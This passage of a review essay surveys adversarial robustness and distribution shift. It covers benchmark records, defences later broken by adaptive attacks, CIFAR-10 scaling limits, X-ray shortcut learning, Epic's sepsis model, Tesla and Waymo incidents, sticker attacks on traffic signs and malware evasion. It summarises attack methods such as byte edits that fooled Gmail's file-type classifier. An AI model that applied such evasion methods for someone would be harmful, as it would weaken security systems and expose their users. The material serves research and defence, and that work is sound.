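The surveys compare different models at one point in time. Comparing the best results from different years shows how much progress researchers have made on each failure.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

Most work on resisting attacks uses CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In 2018, an adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy on this test. A 2019 model that also learned from unlabelled photographs reached 59.53%, according to an older RobustBench table reproduced on Nicholas Carlini's web page *Initial Query*. Progress then slowed, and the record in 2023 was 71.07%.

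Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record for robust accuracy to 73.71% by adversarially training a larger network on 500 million examples, most of them synthetic. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, improved on this without further adversarial training by adding a step to the trained network that suppresses small deviations of its internal features from their averages. Attacks depend on these deviations, which ordinary classification hardly needs. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, came close to the record with a different architecture and lost less clean accuracy.

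| Year | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Early adversarial training | about 87% | 47% |
| 2019 | Added unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2023 | Added synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The table slightly understates the early progress because the 2018 figure comes from PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack, which produced the other figures. The table may also overstate the latest progress. An attack adapted to the record model's design reduces its accuracy to 73.10%, just below the network's accuracy under AutoAttack before Amini and colleagues modified it. The point and a half they gained may therefore reflect a weakness of AutoAttack.

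Much of the gain in adversarial robustness since 2019 comes from more training images. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller version of their network on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, its accuracy was 77.16% on clean images and 56.85% under PGD attack. When a diffusion model supplied nine-tenths of the training images, those figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. This fits the theorems on how much data robust learning needs.

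Some of the benefit may come from synthetic images that resemble the test images. According to *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025), training on the most similar 1% of the synthetic images can give about as much robustness as training on all of them. The test images that benefit most also have the closest matches. If this resemblance explains some of the benefit, the networks would be less robust on new photographs than the leaderboard suggests.

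In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 33.58% accuracy on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard, also by Amini and colleagues, keeps 62.12%. But the leaderboard has no models from after 2024, and it omits two better results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54%, presumably with the same budget.

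### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually compare a robust model with earlier robust models, which hides what a developer gives up by using one. *VanillaBench* measures this cost for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench by comparing each one's clean accuracy with that of ordinary models. The average losses, in percentage points, are:

| Test | Robust models | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against the same or a similar architecture |
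|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has small pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but 100 classes instead of ten. The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces clean accuracy, although about half the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody has published a clean accuracy for the exact one. Only two of the models are more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

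The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.56%, 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time. Those from 2024 averaged 77.35%, about 14 points below. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' vision transformer is 3.7 points below the best ordinary model, a smaller loss than any of the 98 models in the table's first row had.

Losing a few points of accuracy can still matter a great deal when ordinary models make few errors. Without an attacker, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model is 99.5% accurate and the most robust one on the leaderboard is 93.6% accurate, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many errors. A developer who expects few attacks may reasonably choose the ordinary model.

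### Defences that later attacks broke

The records above come from the defences that have held up. Many others had high published robust accuracy but lost most of it when someone designed a better attack. Croce and Hein retested 49 defences in 2020 and found that eight had robust accuracy more than 30 percentage points below the published figure.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) traces the pattern back to defensive distillation, an early defence that Carlini and Wagner broke with a stronger search for adversarial examples. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from one conference. All seven made the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding a processing step with no gradient. The networks still made errors, which an attacker could find by replacing that step with a smooth approximation.

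Later designers knew about this problem and tried to attack their own defences properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen such defences they examined from leading conferences. No single attack worked against all of them, so the group had to study each defence and target its weakest part, which a standard test such as AutoAttack cannot do.

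Diffusion purification, a more recent example, adds noise to an input and has a diffusion model restore a clean picture, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. Early tests used faulty gradients through the many restoration steps and tried only one random restoration per image. Talluri describes 2025 work in which Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and sampled the random restorations properly. The defense's robustness then collapsed, even when the system took a majority vote over several restorations.

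Adversarial training has held up better than most alternatives, but TRADES, a widely used variant, can also mask gradients under some training settings, which makes a model appear more robust than it is. Defences also perform poorly when the attacker can choose among several kinds of attack. In one benchmark that Talluri reviews, 16 models faced nine attacks at 20 strengths, and their accuracy under the worst of these was below random guessing.

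Anyone who runs the same model on the same photographs gets nearly the same score, so scores on shifted data do not have this history. But they become misleading when the test photographs come to resemble the training data.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw a pessimistic lesson from this record in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They call small-perturbation attacks on classifiers a "toy" problem, with a clear goal for the attacker, a budget that limited the changes, gradients that automated the search, and accuracy as the measure of success. Even this problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

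Their main concern is that researchers have moved on to language models, which lack these advantages. Harmful answers are hard to define formally, almost any text may count as an attack, and people still found more damaging inputs by hand than automatic methods did. Testers often use another language model to judge the answers, and an attack may fool that model too. Companies also change their models without notice, so others cannot repeat a test.

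Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing views that preventing one kind of behaviour may be easier than classifying every possible image correctly, and that slow progress on real security problems may be worth more than fast progress on artificial ones. Their argument about language models does not directly apply to narrow systems, which usually have a clear task and measure of error. But many narrow systems also face attackers who are not limited to small pixel changes, such as malware writers, and defining the allowed attacks for those systems is about as hard as it is for language models.

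### A predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a formula to the loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images. In its simplest form, it is

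L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The group estimated the other values from the training runs. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they become. Synthetic images of lower quality raise both B and E.

By this formula, the previous record model was too large for the amount of data it had learned from. A network less than a third of its size, using the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, about one point higher.

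But the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation the group's best network needed.

The compute estimate is a long extrapolation from one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could change the curve. Nobody has yet come close enough to 90% to test the predicted ceiling. The estimate mainly suggests that scaling up 2024 methods will not be enough.

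Bartoldson and colleagues then investigated why the curve levels off below 100%. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three team members classified the same attacked images and got about 64% right, 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, got 44% right.

The group judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. On 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had, for example, made a horse look like another animal. The rest showed no clear object.

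Pixel changes of up to 8/255 can change an image's correct label, although researchers chose that limit because the label should survive it. The defence may be part of the reason, because a robust network ignores changes that people cannot see, so an attacker has to make changes that affect people too. As networks improve, a growing share of the remaining "errors" may be images whose original labels are no longer correct.

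Assuming people would correctly classify every attacked image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. These figures are rough because the study had only three human participants, all from the research team. They still suggest that invalid images explain part of the gap to 100% accuracy, but that most of the network's errors are real.

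### Natural-shift test sets since their release

Progress on natural shifts has been much faster. CLIP happened to have the same ImageNet accuracy as an ordinary ResNet-101, which makes the comparison unusually clean. Radford, Kim and colleagues reported both sets of scores when they introduced CLIP in 2021. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, trained a similar but larger model on 5.4 billion captioned images:

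| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | 76.2% | 64.3% | 32.6% | 2.7% |
| CLIP, largest version (2021) | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% | 77.1% |
| Perception Encoder, largest version (2025) | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% | 92.6% |

Research groups prepare and score ObjectNet differently, so these figures are not comparable with the 17.9% that Liu and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50. In the table, the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 shrinks from 11.9 points to 6.1 and then 5.2. The 2025 model scores higher on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A than on ImageNet itself. Those two sets have fewer classes, which makes them easier in one respect, but no model could have come close to these scores a decade ago.

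Unlike adversarial training, this remedy did not lower clean accuracy. The 2025 model is better than the ResNet-101 on every set in the table.

Newer models look somewhat more robust on ImageNet-A than they are, because its photographs were chosen to make ResNet-50 fail and may not make a different network fail. A new collection chosen to make the 2025 model fail would presumably lower its score again, much as an adapted attack lowers the score of a defence. ImageNetV2 has no such bias, and a clear gap remains on it.

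When ImageNet-C came out in 2019, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged about 39% accuracy on its synthetic corruptions. Most of the newer models tested for *LAION-C* in 2025 scored near 60% or higher on ImageNet-C. That study grouped the images into 16 broad classes for some comparisons, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

Researchers still use these sets as standard tests. Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, used them to study a common way of reducing the computation that vision transformers need. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and the method discards redundant patches as the image passes through the network. This barely changed accuracy on clean images but reduced it more on corrupted ones. Discarding more of the patches in later layers recovered 83% of the loss with the same amount of computation. A developer who compresses a model may therefore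 make it less robust to distribution shift without noticing any change on the usual test set.

### Generalisation or familiar images

The higher scores could mean that models now cope better with unfamiliar images, or that the images are no longer unfamiliar, since web-scale training data include drawings, odd viewpoints and blurred photographs.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by removing images from CLIP's training data and retraining it. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), they removed the images most similar to the test sets. Accuracy fell on some sets but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test images do not explain CLIP's success. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they removed whole styles of image, for example by training only on natural photographs and testing on drawings. A large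 part of CLIP's advantage then disappeared, which suggests that CLIP needs training images in the same style as the test images, though not near-copies of them.

*LAION-C* instead tests models on six distortions that rarely occur on the web, each at five strengths. One replaces small tiles of the picture with other pictures of similar colour. Another cuts the picture into bent vertical lines, and a third changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The other three add coloured shapes, stickers or digital glitches.

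The researchers checked that these distortions were less familiar than the old ones. They easily found web images that looked like ImageNet-C's noise, blur and fog. They also measured each test set's distance from a large web collection in CLIP's internal representation, which was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. CLIP learned from web images, so this measure is not neutral, but most models were also less accurate on LAION-C, which suggests that its distortions are less familiar.

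Accuracy on LAION-C was much lower on average than on ImageNet-C and varied far more between models. Many models that had looked equally robust on ImageNet-C therefore differed in how well they handled unfamiliar distortions. But the strongest models did well on LAION-C too, which is hard to explain by familiarity alone. The progress since 2018 seems to come from both wider coverage and better generalisation, though the studies don't show how much each contributed.

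The distinction hardly matters to developers whose systems will only receive the kinds of images found on the web, because covering those kinds in training is a good remedy. It does matter when a system will receive data that nobody posts online.

### Hospitals, wildlife cameras and online comments

WILDS, a collection of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, covers shifts of this kind. It includes tissue samples, satellite images, molecules, computer code, product reviews and online comments. Each dataset has a shift that arises in actual use, such as a change of hospital, country or customer.

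In one task, a network has to detect tumours in small images of lymph-node tissue. Ordinary networks trained on samples from three hospitals were 93.2% accurate on new images from those hospitals and 70.3% accurate on images from another hospital. Both figures varied by several points between training runs. In a text task, a detector of toxic comments was 92.2% accurate overall but only 56.0% accurate on the group of comments it handled worst. Comments were grouped by which identities they mentioned and whether they were toxic.

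Koh, Sagawa and colleagues also tried several training methods designed for distribution shift. None was consistently better than ordinary training.

Broader training data helped, but did not close the gap between familiar and new conditions. One WILDS task is to identify animals in wildlife camera images, with a score from 0 to 100 that counts rare and common species equally. The original networks scored 47.0 on familiar cameras and 31.0 on new ones. By the end of 2022, a fine-tuned CLIP model had raised these scores to 59.9 and 46.0, but the difference between them had only fallen from 16 points to 14. This reduction is modest compared with the one on ObjectNet, where the gap nearly disappeared, and it suggests that the large gains on web photographs overstate progress on distribution shift in general.

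### People as a yardstick

A robust accuracy of 75% can't be compared directly with an ImageNet-A accuracy of 93%. Robust accuracy counts an image as correct only if no change within a small limit causes an error, while ImageNet-A accuracy is based on a single fixed version of each photograph. Researchers can also lower either number by making the test harder, either by allowing attacks to change the image more or by choosing more difficult photographs. Human performance on the same images can serve as a common reference.

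On shifted data, the best models have caught up with people on some tests. For *LAION-C*, 19 people sorted distorted pictures into 16 classes, with 2.5 seconds to view each picture and 2 seconds to answer. The best of 58 models matched or beat the best of these people, whereas people had outperformed models in earlier experiments. The time limit may have held people back, but the distortions were as new to them as to the models. People are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, but even the 2025 model above loses five points.

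A fair comparison between people and networks is harder to make for attacks. PGD needs the classifier's gradient, which nobody can compute for a person. Researchers can only show people images made to fool a network, so the 96.46% from Bartoldson and colleagues does not measure how well people would do against an attack on their own vision, and probably overestimates it.

Small perturbations can affect people too. Bartoldson and colleagues review experiments in which attacks on ordinary networks also misled people, but only when they had very little time to look. Attacks on robust networks can mislead people even when they have unlimited time. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two slightly altered versions of one photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, when neither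 showed a cat. People chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on the 255-step scale. The effect was slight. Changes of up to 4 steps leave an ordinary ResNet-50 with almost no correct answers, while people still see what the photograph shows.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks that resist small perturbations also classify images more as people do. The researchers took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. For instance, one classifier might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. The search produced 1,008 such pictures, and 60 people chose between the two labels for each picture they saw.

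The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, while each classifier, tested on the pictures made with it, predicted the answer only 49% to 51% of the time. The experiment's design partly forces this result, because whenever two classifiers choose opposite labels, exactly one of them agrees with the person, so their average accuracy has to be 50%. It is more informative that none of the four classifiers was consistently closer to people than the others, and that the search could find clear disagreements for every pair of classifiers and every combination of labels.

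A second comparison avoids this problem. Reznik and colleagues showed the same pictures to 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making them. The classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures came from a search for disagreement between robust models, so the gap on ordinary photographs is surely smaller. But without a pixel budget, which would have kept the pictures close to existing photographs, the search readily found errors in networks that adversarial training had made robust to changes within such a budget.

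## Failures in deployed systems

Benchmarks show how badly a system can fail, but records from hospitals, roads and security companies are better evidence of which failures cause harm in practice and what operators can do about them. These records also cover systems that don't work from images, such as sepsis predictors, which use patient data, and malware detectors, which use program files.

### X-ray networks that recognise the hospital

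*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network in Indiana. The study scored each pneumonia detector by its AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

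A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading because pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of NIH's, so a rule that ranks patients only by hospital scores 0.861 on the mixed test set. That rule is useless within a single hospital, where the network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). The network therefore did about as well in Indiana as in the hospitals that supplied its training data.

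The effect of the shift is clearer in networks trained at a single hospital. The network trained at NIH scored 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, while the one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop.

Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the spurious correlation. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The stronger correlation therefore made the network look better in the usual test, which uses new patients from the same hospitals.

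Networks can easily identify which hospital an image came from. One trained to do this was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but it could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image alone. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards without error, apparently because the two used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so a system trained only on one hospital's images may still rely on which scanner took them.

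Early COVID-19 detectors could use an even stronger shortcut, because their developers often took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector using 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly cropped from journal figures, and more than 112,000 NIH X-rays of people without the disease. The detector did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A detector trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, although its positive and negative images came from the same region.

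Simpler models had the same problem. The drop remained when the researchers counted only Spanish X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling does not explain it.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray to confirm that the detector relied on markings. The detector's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 of their former value for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size nearly always had less effect.

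The same exchange would also work as an attack, because anyone able to change the marker could change the diagnosis. An attacker limited to small pixel changes could not do this. A spurious feature that is easy to alter exposes the system to both adversarial manipulation and distribution shift, and a network that ignored the marker would be safer from both.

Testing a detector at an outside hospital does not reveal every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues point out that some, such as the patient's position, predict the disease in several hospitals, so a detector can pass the test without relying on signs of disease in the lungs. Checking the data beforehand may catch others. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists. It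 found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals.

Broader data is less dependable here than it was for natural shift in web photographs, where it was the best remedy. Pooling data from two hospitals created the shortcut in the pneumonia study, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also warns that adding data does not necessarily help.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

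Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software, introduced a model that uses patients' records to calculate their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

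Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which one of the researchers calls imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The AUC of 0.63 therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change of label, and making the model more robust to new patients would not fix the second. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

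Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems after each had tuned and installed it. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

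| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old model, running silently on the same visits, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse at every site. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because Epic had also redesigned the model. One suspected fault in the old version was that it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion.

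Even after tuning, a threshold that suits one hospital does not suit another. Emory's threshold of 37 would miss more cases at Michigan than Michigan's own threshold of 14. Between 74% and 87% of flagged visits were false alarms, depending on the site. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Cars in glare, floods and road works

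*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists nine crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. The crashes, one of them fatal, happened in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in 2021 and added software to detect when the cameras could not see well. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, that software gave no warning or gave one only immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

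In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its Tesla FSD investigation, which then covered 3.2 million cars, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. In July the agency asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

Fog is a standard image corruption in laboratory tests, and adversarial training made image classifiers worse at handling it. In the Tesla crashes, the system also failed to detect that it could not see, a failure that accuracy on foggy images does not measure.

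Other failures occurred after the system had recognised the hazard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded 40 mph road in April 2026, detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Better recognition alone would not have prevented the flood incident, because the car needed a different rule for acting on what it had detected.

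### Altered signs on commercial cars

Researchers have studied attacks on cars extensively. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving. To see whether such results hold more widely, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published attacks on four recent car models from leading brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). Each attack uses a printed sticker to stop a car from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph sign.

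The group had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers to fool two public detectors and hoped they would also fool the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The group tested each combination three times. Only two worked, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and they worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers.

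One likely reason is that the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the sticker has a 90% chance of preventing each detection, the sign stays hidden only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory in this way, some attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

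Memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance to the stickers. The car without memory withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that failed does remember stop signs. Another probable reason is that the cars' networks differ from the public detectors.

These tests may underestimate what an attacker could do. The cars approached at 5 mph, which gave them plenty of time to detect the sign. The group also did not try to make the cars detect signs that were not there. A car's memory protects it against attacks that hide signs, but makes it easier to fool with false ones, because one false detection is enough. If such an attack had a 10% chance of success at each of ten moments, it would work 65% of the time.

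### Malware, where attackers cause the shift

In security, the two failures are often impossible to separate. A malware writer whose program gets caught changes it until it gets through, then sends it to many targets. This attack appears in the detector's data as a gradual change in what malware looks like. The detector's errors help cause that change, because writers abandon the programs it catches and reuse the ones it misses. The same process affects spam filters when senders misspell words or put their text inside pictures.

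Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues measured how malware detectors' performance decayed over time in *TESSERACT* (2019), using about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained detectors on the first year and tested them month by month on the next two. Drebin, a well-known detector, averaged an F1 score of about 0.58 over the two test years. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed malware and false alarms.

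Pendlebury and colleagues designed the study to separate real decay from faults in earlier experiments. Many researchers had mixed old and new apps at random, so their detectors trained on malware newer than some of the apps they were tested on. Others had combined malware from one period with harmless apps from another, which let a detector score well by recognising an app's age. The study removed both faults and kept malware at a realistic 10% of the test apps. This isolates the effect of time but not its causes. New versions of Android, new kinds of crime and deliberate evasion all change the apps, and researchers can't distinguish these causes by date alone. They would need evidence of intent, such as successive versions of one program that differ only in what the detector reads.

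### What attackers do

Real attackers seldom need a tiny perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues observed in 2018 that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. Wind can knock a sign over too, so a safe car has to handle missing signs whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

Apruzzese and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 from case studies with industry, in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Criminals got past a commercial phishing-page detector with simple methods, such as blurring or cropping the logo of the company they were imitating. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that Apruzzese's group could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise concludes that adversarial examples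 are only one of the methods attackers can use.

Network intrusion detectors are hard to fool with standard gradient-based attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives several reasons. Outsiders can't see the model's parameters and usually can't query it. Its features also constrain one another, so an attacker can't change them as freely as pixels in an image. According to the paper, the most practical attack is to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model.

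But a product that includes a public model is easier to attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studied the network that Gmail uses to identify a file's type before sending the file to a suitable malware scanner. Google has published this network, so the researchers could compute gradients. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, they misled the network in 90% of cases. Google has since deployed a hardened version, which they misled in only 20% of cases by changing 50 bytes. The paper also considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the most effective ones, which requires no gradients. The fact that known criminal attacks haven't used gradients is therefore weak evidence that these models are safe.

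### Why the record is uneven

In medicine and driving, reports of harm from distribution shift far outnumber reports of attacks, but the count is biased because attacks are less likely to be noticed and reported. Distribution shift happens without anyone intending it. Fog, for example, affects every car on the road, and a crash leaves wreckage and witnesses and must be reported by law. When an attack on a malware detector succeeds, the malicious file is marked harmless. The victim may never learn of the attack, or may discover a resulting theft without learning that a classifier failed. Companies also have reasons to keep such incidents quiet.

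Failures under distribution shift also go unnoticed. Hospitals used the first sepsis model for years before outside tests exposed its weakness, because a missed alert looks like an ordinary case of sepsis. NHTSA believes limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes. It is also hard to judge risk from the nine known crashes without the distance driven, so the agency has asked Tesla for monthly mileage. Research papers instead over-report system failures, because successful attacks are easier to publish than unsuccessful ones.

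The record shows that distribution shift harms people in medicine and driving, and that attackers are a constant presence in security. It does not support an estimate of how much more often one failure occurs than the other.

### Remedies in operation

Operators can reduce both failures without retraining a network to be more robust. For distribution shift, the usual steps are local validation, monitoring, retraining and refusal to operate in unfamiliar conditions. In the sepsis results, each hospital needed its own threshold, which is a reason to validate locally.

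Waymo's road works recall shows how monitoring and refusal work together. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones six times in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, partly because the software gave priority to avoiding other hazards. The changes made after Phoenix had not covered this variant of the problem, much as training on one type of input corruption often fails to help with another. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, changed the software and enabled more help from remote staff. Because it owns the cars, it could update all of those capable of driverless operation within two weeks.

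A system can refuse to operate only if it recognizes that it should. Tesla's software was supposed to detect poor visibility using the same cameras that the glare or fog had impaired. After the flood, Waymo used weather-based controls and maps to keep its cars away from roads likely to flood, which works even if a car misjudges the water. The drawback is that Waymo also loses service on days when those roads turn out to be dry.

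Operators defend against attackers by limiting access to the model, adding sensors and preparing to respond to incidents. Limiting access slows the search for weaknesses, but anyone can buy a car or an antivirus program and experiment with it. An extra sensor forces the attacker to deceive two instruments at once. Incident response includes handling reports from researchers, as when Wang and colleagues told the manufacturer of the vulnerable car about the two attacks that worked.

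Several of these measures help with both kinds of failure, more clearly than the training remedies do. Radar can detect a vehicle ahead when glare or a projected image causes the camera system to miss it. Monitoring can reveal errors caused by a new type of fraud or a new scanner, and a fast update corrects either kind.

Retraining a network on foggy images brings lasting gains because fog doesn't adapt to the network, but malware writers do adapt to a retrained detector, so its operator has to keep retraining it. Frequent updates still help, since an attack designed for last month's model may fail on this month's. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* found that continual retraining can weaken attacks even without adversarial examples in the training data. Attackers can also exploit a system's refusal to act on unreliable input.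 If a car stops whenever its cameras seem unreliable, someone can stop it with a bright light.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

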